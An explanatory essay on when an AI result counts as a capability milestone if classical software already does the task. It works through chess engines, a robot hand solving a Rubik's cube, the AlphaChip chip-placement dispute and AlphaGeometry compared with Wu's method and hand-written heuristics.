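# What Counts as an AI Capability Milestone When Classical Software Already Does the Task

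## What does it mean to say that ordinary software already does it?

In artificial intelligence, a *capability milestone* is a stated task whose first achievement by an AI system counts as a sign of progress, such as driving a car across a city. In one survey, AI researchers were asked to forecast when AI would sort lists, although every computer already does this. The sort button in a spreadsheet runs a procedure that programmers worked out decades ago. One common version splits a list of numbers in half, sorts each half the same way, and merges the halves by repeatedly taking the smaller of the two numbers at the front. The survey question makes sense only if its wording specifies how the machine must sort, for instance by working out a method from examples instead of receiving one from a programmer.

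The same difficulty arises, less visibly, in theorem proving, mathematical optimisation, planning and game design. A laboratory announces an advance by its neural network, and a critic answers that an older program already does the same thing. Both can be right, because "AI can now do this" has several meanings.

*Classical software* is a program whose method people wrote out in full, with no part learned from data, like the one in a pocket calculator. A *solver* is a general classical program that takes a formally stated problem and searches for a solution, or for a proof that none exists. A school might give a solver its rooms, teachers and classes and get back a timetable. A *learned model*, such as the neural network a phone uses to recognise faces, gets its behaviour mainly from training on data or experience. A *hybrid system* combines a learned model with classical software. A navigation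 app is a hybrid if a learned model predicts the traffic and a search algorithm then computes the quickest route.

In *Symbolic Computation in Software Science*, the mathematician Bruno Buchberger (2021) explains why some tasks suit classical programming and others suit machine learning by looking at how people specify the problem. Sorting has a complete specification: the output must hold the same numbers as the input, each no larger than the next. A programmer can reason from that to a method and prove it correct. Nobody can write such a specification for deciding whether an English sentence reports that two people cooperated. For problems like that, machine learning starts from a program with many unset constants and adjusts them until its answers match a large set of labelled examples. If Buchberger is right, this would explain why critics so often find older programs in mathematics,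 planning and games, where the rules are exact.

### Four readings, applied to chess

On the *outcome reading*, the milestone "AI plays chess better than any human" is met when any machine does so, whatever its method. On this reading, it was met in 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* still lists Deep Blue among the AI systems that have outperformed humans at a single task.

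The *method reading* requires a learned model, so the date of the milestone depends on whether hybrids count. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program of 2017, learned chess by playing against itself, but a hand-written search procedure used its network to evaluate possible continuations at every move. If hybrids don't count, the milestone requires a network that picks moves without searching ahead. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies such a network, BT4, from the open-source project Leela Chess Zero, and credits it with grandmaster strength from a single pass through the network. The paper's own match evidence is slight, with five wins in five games against a player rated above 2100, which is well below grandmaster level. Even grandmaster strength would not satisfy the strictest version of the method reading, which requires the network to be "better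 than any human".

On the *generality reading*, the milestone is met only when a system that does many other tasks also does this one. Deep Blue could only play chess. AlphaZero's training method also worked for Go and the Japanese game shogi, though each game needed its own trained network. Language models are better candidates, but early ones played far worse than specialised programs. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues, 2024) reports a rating of 1755 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct against other programs on the chess site Lichess, compared with 2713 for the chess engine Stockfish at the setting used. GPT-4 was left out because an earlier test had found that it struggled to finish a game without illegal moves. Those models are now old, but they came a quarter of a century after Deep Blue and were still not close to its 1997 level.

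Second Thoughts' *Toward Better AI Milestones* adopts the generality reading for scientific discovery. Its proposed milestone excludes results from special-purpose systems such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's protein structure predictor, on the grounds that a narrow tool can be very useful without indicating progress toward general intelligence.

The remaining reading, the *added-value reading*, requires the system to make possible something that existing tools did not. Deep Blue qualifies because no earlier machine had beaten a reigning world champion in a match. A searchless network at grandmaster strength does not, at least for someone who only wants good moves, because Stockfish is free and stronger than any human, even on old hardware. The same network may be very useful to a researcher who wants to find out how a neural network plans. Whether a system qualifies therefore depends on the user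 and on the *baseline*, the existing method or simple substitute with which one compares the new result.

Under the outcome reading, a program nobody had in mind can also meet a milestone. Second Thoughts gives the example of *The Policeman's Beard Is Half Constructed*, a 1984 book by a simple program called Racter. If the milestone is the first published fiction by an AI, Racter met it with a book that interested people only because a computer wrote it.

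### Hand-written programs that people called AI

In the field's early decades, few programs learned anything, and people called a program AI because of what it did. In 1956 Allen Newell, Herbert Simon and Cliff Shaw described the Logic Theorist, a program that proved theorems in formal logic. They tried it on *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic. According to the reference site History of Information, the program proved 38 of the book's first 52 theorems and found a new and better proof of Theorem 2.85.

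The program's rules were explicit enough for people to carry out by hand. *The Primal Scene of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) reproduces Simon's recollection of an evening in January 1956 when he and Newell gave index cards to his wife, his three children and some graduate students. Each card held a subroutine written in English or part of the program's memory, and each person acted as the component on their card.

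In *This Could Be Important*, the historian Pamela McCorduck nonetheless calls the Logic Theorist the first working AI program. Swarthmore College's *The Logic Theorist and its children* gives a reason for the label that does not depend on learning: it was arguably the first program to show novel behaviour.

Deep Blue belongs to the same tradition. Ruoss and colleagues describe it as a culmination of early computer chess, which combined explicit search with heuristics, or rules of thumb for judging a position. Such a program tries its possible moves, the opponent's replies, its own answers, and so on to some depth. It then scores the final positions and picks the move that leads to the best score if the opponent also plays well. Critics soon said this was brute force and no sign of understanding.

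Their reaction is a standard example of the *AI effect*. *In Defense of the Turing Test and its Legacy* (2025) defines this as the tendency to assume that a task requires intelligence until a machine succeeds at it, and then to decide that it never did. In her history *Machines Who Think*, McCorduck called it an odd paradox that other fields absorb AI's successes and leave AI researchers with only the problems they have not solved. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed in 2002 that once people understand how a system works, they regard it as just computation. Alan Turing had made a similar point in 1948, writing that we feel little temptation to imagine intelligence in a machine whose behaviour we can explain and predict.

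The best-known formulation, "Artificial Intelligence is whatever hasn't been done yet", misquotes the computer scientist Larry Tesler. According to his *CV*, he said around 1970 that "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". He was talking about people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence and so must find another word for whatever a machine or an animal can do. The popular version is about the fortunes of a research field, which is closer to McCorduck's point. An example of her point might be A\*, a method for finding short paths through a network, which Packt's *Always One Step Ahead* describes as a novel AI technique in the 1960s and a commonplace algorithm now.

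Such a change of mind is not always a bias. Marvin Minsky defined AI as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them, and *AI Evaluation* (2014) observes that machines do these things without being intelligent. People chose chess as a test of reasoning because it seemed to need reasoning and was easy to score, but search plus heuristics turned out to be enough. Anyone who then thought less of chess as a test had learned something true about chess. It would still be a mistake to deny that Deep Blue met the milestone people had set.

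Buchberger makes the opposite complaint, that AI gets credit for work done by ordinary algorithms. He writes that a car's navigation system would have seemed unbelievably intelligent thirty years ago, though drivers now take it for granted, and that calling an algorithm AI because its problem once looked hard is marketing. He regards automated reasoning, graph search and expert systems as ordinary algorithmic methods that came to be called AI, and thinks machine learning is essentially the only method that was called AI from the start. When he founded his research institute in 1985, symbolic integration was considered an AI task, much like chess, and he hesitated between "symbolic computation" and "artificial intelligence" for the institute's name. Bender (2026) goes further and argues that the term "artificial intelligence" was marketing from the start, used by John McCarthy and his co-authors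 to group diverse problems together in a 1955 grant proposal.

So one side considers a route-finding program an AI success that never got credit, and the other considers it an algorithm mislabeled as AI. No experiment could settle this, since the two sides agree about everything the program does, but they could settle it by saying which reading they mean.

### Stockfish changes category

The categories themselves do not hold still. Stockfish, a free chess engine that volunteers develop, was for years a good example of classical software. It had a search procedure and an evaluation function, which gives each position a number. Experts wrote the evaluation by hand out of chess concepts, then tuned it by having versions of the engine play one another. (The tuning means that even here "no part learned from data" is a slight idealisation.)

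On 6 August 2020 the developers added a small neural network as a second way to evaluate positions. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the network works within the same search and does the same job as the hand-written formula. It runs fast enough on an ordinary processor because most moves change only part of its calculation. In a test of 60,000 games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and drew the rest, for a score of 63%, or a lead of about 93 points on chess's Elo rating scale.

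For a while the engine carried both evaluations. The developers removed the hand-written one from the code in August 2023, by which time it was about 250 Elo points weaker, according to the documentation that *SF wiki exploration* quotes. They announced the removal with the release of Stockfish 16.1 in February 2024. They kept the search, which now examines more than 500 million positions a second on the best hardware. Stockfish was an example of classical software that played superhuman chess in 2019, but it no longer is, because it has become a hybrid.

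The network's knowledge also has mixed origins. Ruoss and colleagues report that the network in Stockfish 16 was trained on evaluations from an earlier Stockfish, which used human chess heuristics. For Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, the developers used a strong network from Leela, whose networks learn by self-play, to rescore all of the hundreds of billions of training positions.

Ruoss and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, did the reverse and used a chess engine to train a neural network. They took 10 million human games from Lichess and had Stockfish 16 estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position, with 50 milliseconds for each estimate. This produced 15.3 billion values and took the equivalent of 8,864 days of computing on one machine. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind language models, to predict the values. To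 play, the program uses the network to predict the value of each legal move and chooses the move with the highest value, without examining the opponent's replies.

The largest version reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895 in fast games against humans on Lichess. Memorization cannot explain this, since almost every game soon reaches positions that were not in the training data. Against other programs, its rating was only 2299. To explain the gap, the researchers suggest that humans resign lost games while programs play on, that programs punish tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable. Opponents who played on were a real difficulty because, when several moves all looked certain to win, the network could switch between plans and fail to win. The researchers therefore let Stockfish choose among the top five moves whenever all of them scored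 above 99%, so the version that played people online used some search.

On the method reading, this is still a success because a learned model plays very strong chess. But much of the search had only moved from the game to the preparation of the training data. Ruoss and colleagues say that a model trained this way is unlikely to do much better than its teacher, and that theirs is too slow to be a practical engine. On the added-value reading, then, it gave chess players nothing new, though it did show that a network can learn a good approximation of a search algorithm.

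### Calculators and chess engines in one table

*Position: Levels of AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023), a well-known paper from Google DeepMind, attempts to rank all these programs together. It sets out stages on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a system at least as capable as a human at most tasks. It grades systems by performance and divides them into narrow and general. The narrow half of its table follows.

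| Level | Minimum performance | Examples of narrow systems |
|---|---|---|
| 0, No AI | none given | calculator software, compilers |
| 1, Emerging | equal to an unskilled human, or somewhat better | simple rule-based programs such as SHRDLU (1971) |
| 2, Competent | 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson |
| 3, Expert | 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 |
| 4, Exceptional (formerly "Virtuoso") | 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
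| 5, Superhuman | better than every human | AlphaFold, AlphaZero, Stockfish |

The first principle of "Levels of AGI" is to judge capabilities rather than processes. The paper keeps to this outcome reading for chess, putting Deep Blue, which used hand-written rules, in the same row of its table as AlphaGo, which relied on neural networks.

The principle fails at the top of the table. A calculator multiplies better than any human, so on performance alone it belongs at Level 5 beside Stockfish. Morris and colleagues place it at Level 0 and give no performance-based reason. They may have excluded it because of its method, or just because nobody has thought of calculators as AI for a long time. A sorting routine would presumably go to Level 0 as well, while a neural network that had learned to sort less reliably could be placed higher. The paper describes the placements as approximate, and calculators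 matter little to its subject, general intelligence. But anyone using the table to decide whether a narrow task counts as an AI achievement would need a rule for telling AI from other software, and the table doesn't include one.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to the division into narrow and general because generality is a matter of degree. They propose five levels based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Morris and colleagues leave open which tasks a general system must master, and what share of them. Until those are specified, two people can both accept the generality reading of a milestone and still disagree about whether a given system has met it.

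## How can one tell which part of a system did the work?

Stockfish's 93-point gain in 2020 came from its neural network, since the search stayed the same. Two experiments can similarly show how much each part of other hybrid systems contributes.

A *removal test* runs the system without one part to see how far the score falls. Researchers call it an ablation. A *replacement test* puts a simple substitute, such as random choice, in place of the learned part and gives it the same computing budget. Each test produces a number:

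- Removal gain = score of the full system − score without the model
- Replacement gain = score of the full system − score with a simple substitute at equal budget

A hypothetical sudoku program uses a classical engine to fill in every number that the rules force. When the engine gets stuck, a learned model guesses a number for one cell, and the engine continues from there, backing up if it reaches a contradiction. In the time allowed, the full program solves 80 puzzles out of 100. Without the model, it cannot guess and solves only 30. If random guesses replace the model's, it solves 75.

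The removal gain of 50 measures how much the program needs guesses, and the replacement gain of 5 measures how much better the model's guesses are than random ones. The other 45 points come from having any guesses, even random ones, which a programmer could have added in a few lines of code. If a laboratory accurately reported only the 50, most readers would still give the model too much credit. The distinction matters for AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind prover in which a network makes suggestions to a proof engine.

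A replacement gain of 5 can still be important if no other program can solve those five extra puzzles. But a difference of five in a hundred is small enough to arise by chance. "Equal budget" can also mean either an equal number of guesses or equal time. A random guess takes almost no computing time, so the substitute might make thousands in the second that the model needs for one. The model will therefore look better when the budget is counted in guesses. Someone who wants puzzles solved should compare by time, but comparing by guesses may be preferable for finding out what the model has learned.

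Removal gains also don't add up to the total score. If the model can't solve anything without the engine, the engine's removal gain is 80 and the model's is 50, which add up to 130 for a system that scores 80. This happens whenever two parts depend on each other, so a large removal gain for one part doesn't show that the other contributed little.

### What makes a comparison unfair

Both tests assume that the two sides competed on the same terms. There are several ways for that to go wrong:

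- The baseline is weak, or nobody has tuned it. A researcher who spends a year on a new method and an afternoon on the old one will probably find that the new one wins.
- One side gets more computing time. With learned models there is also the question of whether the hours of training count.
- The two sides receive the problem in different formats, as when one program gets the exact state of a game and the other has to work it out from a photograph.
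- People have prepared the problem for one side, for instance by translating it into formal language or supplying a good starting point.
- Someone has chosen test problems that suit one side. This needn't be deliberate, because people naturally test a method on the problems they built it for.

### Before, untried, or after

When a classical program matches an AI result, the damage to the AI system's claim depends on when the classical method became available.

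If a classical program had already done the task, the AI system was not the first machine to do it, so a milestone judged by outcome had already been reached. The system may still be the first learned model to do the task, which is a narrower claim.

Sometimes a suitable method existed but nobody had tried it on the problem. In that case the AI system was first, but this doesn't show that the task had been out of reach, because people may not have cared enough about the problem to apply an existing tool. This possibility comes up repeatedly with AlphaEvolve, Google DeepMind's system for discovering algorithms and mathematical constructions.

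If someone invented the classical method afterwards, the AI system was still first, and it still did something that the tools of the time could not. The later method shows only that learning was not the only way to do the task. The AI result may even have helped people find that method, because people search harder once they know that a problem can be solved.

### A robot hand and a Rubik's cube

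In October 2019 OpenAI announced that it had trained two neural networks "to solve the Rubik's Cube with a human-like robot hand". It filed the announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), under the heading "Milestone".

Kociemba's algorithm, a classical method available in ordinary software libraries, computed the sequence of turns needed to unscramble the cube. One neural network estimated the cube's position from three cameras, and another moved the fingers to carry out each turn. Both networks learned entirely in simulation. As they improved, the training program varied the simulation more, changing things like the size of the cube and the friction of the fingers, until the real world was similar enough to conditions they had already met. *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) states that the key problem was "sensing and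 control", not finding the solution.

OpenAI tested its best network ten times on a sequence of 26 quarter-turns, the most any position of the cube requires. To save labour, each trial began with a solved cube and had the hand scramble it, which is equally hard for the fingers. The hand completed the sequence twice and got at least halfway six times. OpenAI reported this as success rates of 20% for the hardest scrambles and 60% for scrambles that take 15 turns to undo. In these trials, sensors inside the cube reported the angle of each face over Bluetooth. With cameras alone, the hand got halfway in two trials out of ten and never finished.

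The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained on Twitter that the announcement was misleading. Wiltz (2019) reports in *Rubik's Cube Solving Robot Hand Sparks Debate in the AI Community* that his main objection was that the system was given an algorithm for solving the cube and did not work out a solution itself. He also criticised the low success rate, the modified hand and cube, and the lack of evidence that the skill carried over to other objects. He called the work impressive and suggested the title "manipulating a Rubik's cube using reinforcement learning".

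OpenAI had mentioned Kociemba's algorithm in the announcement, with a footnote explaining that it wanted to work on perception and dexterous manipulation, which were still difficult for machines. Its head of robotics, Wojciech Zaremba, answered Marcus point by point and said that there were results without the sensors, but they were weaker. When Marcus wrote that the success rate without sensors was zero for a full scramble, Zaremba replied, "Not true Gary." The rate was zero in the ten trials that Akkaya and colleagues published, though Zaremba may have had other runs in mind.

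A removal test would not help much here. The hand has no moves to make without the solver and cannot make them without the networks, so each part's removal gain is the entire score. A replacement test is more informative. Another cube solver could replace Kociemba's with little effect, provided its solutions were about as short. It is much less clear what could have replaced the networks. OpenAI points out that this model of hand had existed for 15 years and that decades of work with general-purpose robot hardware had brought limited success, which suggests that the networks handled the harder part of the task. But the researchers compared their networks only with networks trained in other ways, not with a hand-written controller, so the networks' replacement gain is unknown.

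On the outcome reading, robots had already reached this milestone, since a purpose-built one at MIT solved a cube in 0.38 seconds in 2018. *Learning to Solve a Rubik's Cube with a Dexterous Hand* (2019), which came out three months before OpenAI's announcement, had already combined a classical solver with learned finger movements. Its simulated hand solved 90.3% of 1,400 scrambles of the smaller 2×2×2 cube. OpenAI's advance was to make this approach work on a real, general-purpose hand with the full-sized cube.

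Marcus was right to worry about the wording, though. Wiltz incorrectly wrote in his article about the dispute that OpenAI had taught an AI the rules and methods of solving a cube in simulation.

### Google's chip placement

The robot hand was a fairly easy case because everyone agreed about what each part did, but in chip design the two sides disagree about the measurements themselves.

Before a chip can be wired, someone has to decide where its large components go. These components, called macros, are mostly blocks of memory. Placing them badly makes the wires longer, so the chip is slower and uses more power. In June 2021 researchers at Google reported in *Nature* that a learned system, which they later named AlphaChip, could place macros in under six hours, as well as human experts or better.

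AlphaChip's network places the macros on a grid one at a time. A classical procedure then positions clusters of the much smaller standard cells, and the program scores the layout:

proxy cost = wire length + ½ × density + ½ × congestion

The three terms are scaled estimates. The formula stands in for a full wiring calculation, which would take too long to repeat at every attempt. The network learns to produce layouts with a low cost through reinforcement learning, which is trial and error with a reward.

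One of the baselines in the *Nature* paper was simulated annealing, a classical method from 1983. It starts with some layout and repeatedly makes small random changes, such as swapping two macros. It accepts every change that lowers the cost. To avoid getting stuck with the first decent layout it finds, it also accepts some changes that raise the cost, but fewer as the run goes on. Since annealing can use the same grid and cost formula, putting it in place of the network is almost exactly a replacement test.

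Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, ran that test. Their 2023 replication, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, found that annealing and human experts generally did better than Google's method. In *The False Dawn*, published the same year, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov combined their results with those of an unpublished study from inside Google and concluded that the system lagged behind human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. He also objected that the *Nature* paper had withheld most of the inputs others would need to check it.

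### Google's reply and the second replication

The leaders of the Google work, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean (2024), replied the following year in *That Chip Has Sailed* that the San Diego group had not run their method at all. In the *Nature* study, the network was trained on 20 other chip blocks before the test, and the replication left out this *pre-training*. They compared the omission to testing a version of AlphaGo that had never seen a game of Go. They also objected that the replication used 26 processes to gather experience instead of 512, used 8 graphics processors instead of 16, stopped training too early, and tested on chips of an older type. The replication also, in their account, compared the method with commercial software from years later, which might have built on their own work. They added that Markov had not disclosed that he co-authored the unpublished study or that he worked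 for Synopsys, a company that sells competing tools.

These are good objections, and the San Diego group redid the work in response. For *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, accepted by a journal in December 2025, they started from the pre-trained network Google had released in August 2024, doubled the number of training rounds Google suggested, and used 256 processes to gather experience. They kept the 8 graphics processors because Google's researchers had recommended that setup in a later paper. They also added more modern designs, including the one test chip Google had made public. Their results for that chip were as follows.

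| Method | Estimated wire length (mm) | Proxy cost | Running time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip without pre-training | 958 | 0.772 | 37.9 |
| AlphaChip with Google's pre-training | 939 | 0.761 | 55.2 |
| Simulated annealing | 804 | 0.750 | 11.1 |
| RePlAce, an academic program | 952 | 1.219 | 0.03 |
| Commercial placer from Cadence | 745 | 0.946 | 0.02 |
| Human experts | 931 | 1.126 | not given |

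Google's published run on this chip had a proxy cost of 0.787, so the San Diego group evidently trained AlphaChip properly. Annealing still beat it on both measures, and the commercial program produced the shortest wires in about a minute.

Pre-training made little difference on this chip but mattered a great deal on larger ones. On a version with twice as many macros, the cost was 0.735 with pre-training and 0.876 without it, although the pre-trained network also had more rounds of training. On a version four times the size, the network learned nothing useful without pre-training, so Google was right that leaving it out could cripple the method. On the doubled chip, however, annealing reached 0.729. Pre-training therefore improved AlphaChip's result by 0.141, but using AlphaChip instead of annealing made the result slightly worse. On the largest version, annealing reached 0.693 in 10 hours,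 while AlphaChip reached 0.707 in 189 hours.

Cheng and colleagues also tested three public designs in three manufacturing technologies, this time completing the wiring. Annealing produced shorter wires than pre-trained AlphaChip in seven of nine cases, and the commercial placer did so in all nine. AlphaChip used more computation than either. On one design it used the equivalent of 21,507 processor-hours, against 896 for annealing and fewer than 3 for the commercial tool.

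AlphaChip did better on timing. In most of the nine cases it beat annealing on total timing shortfall, which measures how far signals fall short of the speed the designer wants. The choice of score therefore affects which method wins, and the proxy cost is a poor guide. Across 30 layouts, its rank correlation with final wire length was 0.40, where 1 is perfect agreement, and its correlation with the two timing measures was below 0.1. Goldie and colleagues had replied to an earlier version of this criticism that a weak signal can still be useful for training, as when language models learn by predicting the next word. That is a fair defence of training on the proxy cost, but not of treating a low proxy cost as evidence of a good chip.

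The two sides now agree that AlphaChip does as well without a starting layout from commercial software. In the original replication, Cheng and colleagues found that AlphaChip's wires were up to 10% shorter when its preparatory step began from such a layout, so the commercial software seemed to be contributing to the result. Google tested AlphaChip without the layout on one of its own chip blocks and found no loss. When Cheng's group repeated their own test on a newer version of AlphaChip, they also found no loss.

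### Which tools came first

The objection about later commercial software was only partly right. Cheng and colleagues dropped two programs from the comparison because both had come out after the *Nature* paper. But Cadence's placer had been on sale since 2019, before the first draft of Google's paper in April 2020. On one of the modern designs, the 2019 version produced wires about 13% shorter than AlphaChip's, though with somewhat worse circuit timing.

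The improved annealing program is a harder case because the San Diego group wrote it after 2021 using older methods. It runs 80 searches at once and periodically replaces the worst ones with copies of the best, a technique published in 1994. Researchers could have built it before AlphaChip, but apparently nobody had done so for this problem. The program doesn't affect Google's claim to have been first with a learned system, but it makes the claim that learning was necessary for layouts of this quality look weak.

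In May 2020 Google had engineers rank layouts for 20 blocks of its AI chips without knowing which method had produced them. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program 13 to 4 and another 15 to 1, with the remaining blocks tied. Goldie and colleagues report that Google has since used AlphaChip layouts in several generations of chips, including 25 in a chip from 2024, and that the company would not risk a multibillion-dollar project to make a research paper look good. That is a persuasive argument that the layouts are good, but it does not show that a well-tuned classical program would have done worse. Outsiders also cannot check the ranking, because the blocks are secret and the software licences forbid public comparisons. The chipmaker MediaTek praises the method in Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design*, but says that it combines AlphaChip with the industry's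 best practices, which makes it hard to know how much AlphaChip contributes.

As of 2026 the dispute is unresolved. *Nature* investigated the paper and let it stand in September 2024 with an addendum. Markov's critique, *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*, appeared in a magazine that year and now carries a notice that its publisher is investigating its content and disclosures. The San Diego group wrote in November 2025 that they knew of no published independent reproduction of Google's results. For designs that outsiders can check, the evidence favours annealing and the commercial placer, at least on wire length and the amount of computation needed. Google's claims about its own chips could still be true, since those chips are more advanced than anything in the public tests. The researcher Patrick Madden told *Communications of the ACM* in 2024 that Google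 could end the argument by running the public benchmarks itself, but Google has not published such a comparison.

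## Did AlphaGeometry need its neural network?

Claims about theorem proving are easier to check than claims about secret chip designs, because the problems are public and a proof is either valid or not. AlphaGeometry, which Google DeepMind announced in January 2024, proves plane geometry theorems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading mathematics contest for school students. A classical engine makes all the deductions, and a neural network suggests extra points to draw. Trinh, Wu and colleagues reported in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (2024) that it solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program. In December 2025 another group solved 28 of the same problems without a neural network.

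### From problem to proof

A person first writes the problem in AlphaGeometry's formal language, which has nine kinds of statement, for instance that two segments are equal or that four points lie on one circle. *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) gives as an example the theorem that if two sides of a triangle are equal, the angles opposite them are equal too. The given facts become `triangle a b c; a b = a c`. The goal becomes `eqangle b a b c c b c a`, meaning that the angle between lines BA and BC equals the angle between CB and CA.

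The engine then deduces everything it can from the given facts. One part of it applies geometric rules, such as the rule that if A, B, P and Q lie on a circle, the angles APB and AQB are equal. The other part turns equal angles, ratios and distances into linear equations. Each line gets a variable for its direction, so an equality of angles becomes an equation between differences of directions. Logarithms do the same for ratios, since AB:CD = EF:GH becomes

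log AB − log CD = log EF − log GH

The engine solves these equations by Gaussian elimination, the school method of adding and subtracting equations to get rid of unknowns. For instance, if a − b = b − c and d − c = a − d, then 2b and 2d both equal a + c, so b = d. The two parts pass new facts back and forth until neither can add any more. This usually takes a few seconds, and at most a few minutes.

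On the triangle problem, the engine stops before it reaches the goal because it can only relate points already in the diagram, and the proof needs another one. The network takes the problem as input and suggests D, the midpoint of BC. The engine starts again with D included. BD = DC because D is the midpoint, AB = AC was given, and triangles ABD and ACD share the side AD. The triangles are therefore congruent, so their angles at B and C are equal. Since D lies on BC, these are the angles in the goal, and the program stops.

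The program repeats this loop several times on harder problems, and the proof of one problem from 2015 needs three extra points. In each of up to 16 rounds, the program keeps up to 512 partly built diagrams and considers 32 continuations of each.

The network learned which points to add from examples that the engine had helped to make, much as the chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained learned from Stockfish's evaluations. Trinh and colleagues generated nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, let the engine deduce the consequences, and traced each consequence back to the facts it depended on. Sometimes a proof used a point that the theorem did not mention, like D above. After removing duplicates, they had 100 million theorems with proofs, and 9 million of those proofs used such a point. The training data included no human proofs.

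### The scores in *Nature*

Trinh and colleagues compared AlphaGeometry with other methods, including reduced versions of itself.

| Method | Problems solved out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing whole proofs | 0 |
| Geometric rules alone | 7 |
| Wu's method, an algebraic technique | 10 |
| Full engine (rules and linear algebra) | 14 |
| Full engine, GPT-4 suggesting points | 15 |
| Full engine, hand-written heuristics suggesting points | 18 |
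| AlphaGeometry | 25 |

AlphaGeometry solves 11 fewer problems without its network, but only 7 fewer if hand-written heuristics replace the network. The heuristics came from an older geometry program and have forms like "if OA and OB are equal and perpendicular, extend the line AO beyond O by the same length". To match AlphaGeometry's computing budget, the researchers ran the version with heuristics on 250 parallel workers for an hour and a half. The linear algebra was also new in this paper, but it is classical software. Adding it to the rules solved 7 more problems, the same gain as using the network instead of the heuristics.

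Other tests removed one of the two training stages. AlphaGeometry solved 21 problems without the first stage, in which the network learned from all 100 million proofs, and 23 without the second, which used only proofs with extra points. It also solved 21 when trained on a fifth of the data, and 21 when it kept only 8 partly built diagrams at a time. By a rough conversion from contest marks, an average IMO gold medallist would solve 25.9 of these problems and an average contestant 15.2.

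On a larger set of 231 problems, many of them textbook exercises and famous theorems, AlphaGeometry solved 98.7% and the heuristics 92.2%. In *Newclid*, Sicca, Xia and colleagues (2024) point out that the gap shrinks from about 23 percentage points on the 30 problems to 6.5 on the larger set, and argue that the engine matters much more than the network. They therefore rebuilt the engine first, and their version proved one of the five problems AlphaGeometry had missed. But the larger set is too easy to support their argument well. The percentages mean that the heuristics failed on 18 problems and AlphaGeometry on 3, so the gap could not have been much bigger.

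### Turning diagrams into polynomials

The Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published the earlier method in 1978. It gives every point coordinates, which turns each fact about the diagram into a polynomial equation. It then uses algebra to check whether the goal follows from those equations.

For the triangle with two equal sides, put B at (0, 0), C at (c, 0) and A at (x, y). The sides AB and AC are equal when x² + y² = (x − c)² + y², which simplifies to

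c(c − 2x) = 0

Comparing the slopes of the two sides shows that the angles at B and C are equal when

y(c − 2x) = 0

Multiplying the second expression by c gives the same result as multiplying the first by y. So if the first expression is zero, the second must be too, unless c is zero. The proof doesn't need a midpoint. Its only extra condition is that B and C are different points, and Wu's method finds conditions of this kind automatically.

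More points mean more equations. The method rearranges them so that each introduces one new unknown, then uses them in turn to eliminate unknowns from the goal. If the goal reduces to zero, the theorem holds. In principle this can settle all 30 olympiad problems, but the polynomials can become too large for a computer's memory, and it is hard for a person to learn anything from the calculation. Trinh and colleagues allowed 48 hours per problem and counted 10 solved.

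A few months later, Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, reported solving 15 of the 30 problems. They translated the problems by hand for JGEX, the geometry program Trinh and colleagues had used, and could not express 4 of them in it. A laptop solved 14 of the 15 within five seconds each and the last in three minutes. On the others it generally ran out of memory within five minutes. Trinh and colleagues had allowed far more time, so the difference probably comes from how the two teams wrote the problems for JGEX. The baseline in the *Nature* paper was therefore weaker than it should have been.

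Sinha and colleagues then ran Wu's method alongside AlphaGeometry's engine, without the network, and stopped when either found a proof. This solved 21 problems on the laptop with a limit of five minutes each. However, half of that engine was new in the *Nature* paper, so nobody could have run this exact combination before AlphaGeometry. Wu's method also solved two of the five problems AlphaGeometry missed, so AlphaGeometry and Wu's method together solved 27.

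### Random points and hand-written rules

*Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (Duan, Liang and colleagues, 2025) replaced the network with a short list of rules. Its program, HAGeo, draws the diagram with actual coordinates and looks for coincidences. If three lines pass through one point, that point becomes a candidate. So does a midpoint that lies on a circle, or the foot of a perpendicular that lies on another line. The program also includes some random constructions. It picks a candidate at random in each of six rounds, then runs the engine on the enlarged diagram. If the engine finds no proof, the program starts again with other points. The program uses the coordinates only to choose points, and the engine must still prove everything.

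The researchers also tested a version that ignored the coincidences and added points at random. On the 30 olympiad problems, with up to 4,096 attempts at each, their engine solved 15 alone, 25 with random points, and 28 with HAGeo's heuristics.

The HAGeo paper credits AlphaGeometry with 24 solved problems instead of 25 because its published proof of Problem 1 of the 2020 IMO is wrong. One step assumes, without proof, that three points lie on a line. The error came from the symbolic engine, since the network only suggests points to add to the diagram. An IMO gold medallist checked HAGeo's own proofs by hand.

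A difference of three or four problems out of 30 means little, and Duan and colleagues judged most of the 30 fairly easy. So they assembled 409 competition problems, using difficulty ratings from 1 to 7 given by users of a Chinese mathematics app. The average rating is 3.47, compared with 2.85 for the original 30. The table shows how many problems were solved in each group.

| Difficulty | Problems | AlphaGeometry | Random points, 2,048 attempts | HAGeo, 2,048 attempts | Random points, 8,192 attempts | HAGeo, 8,192 attempts |
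|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
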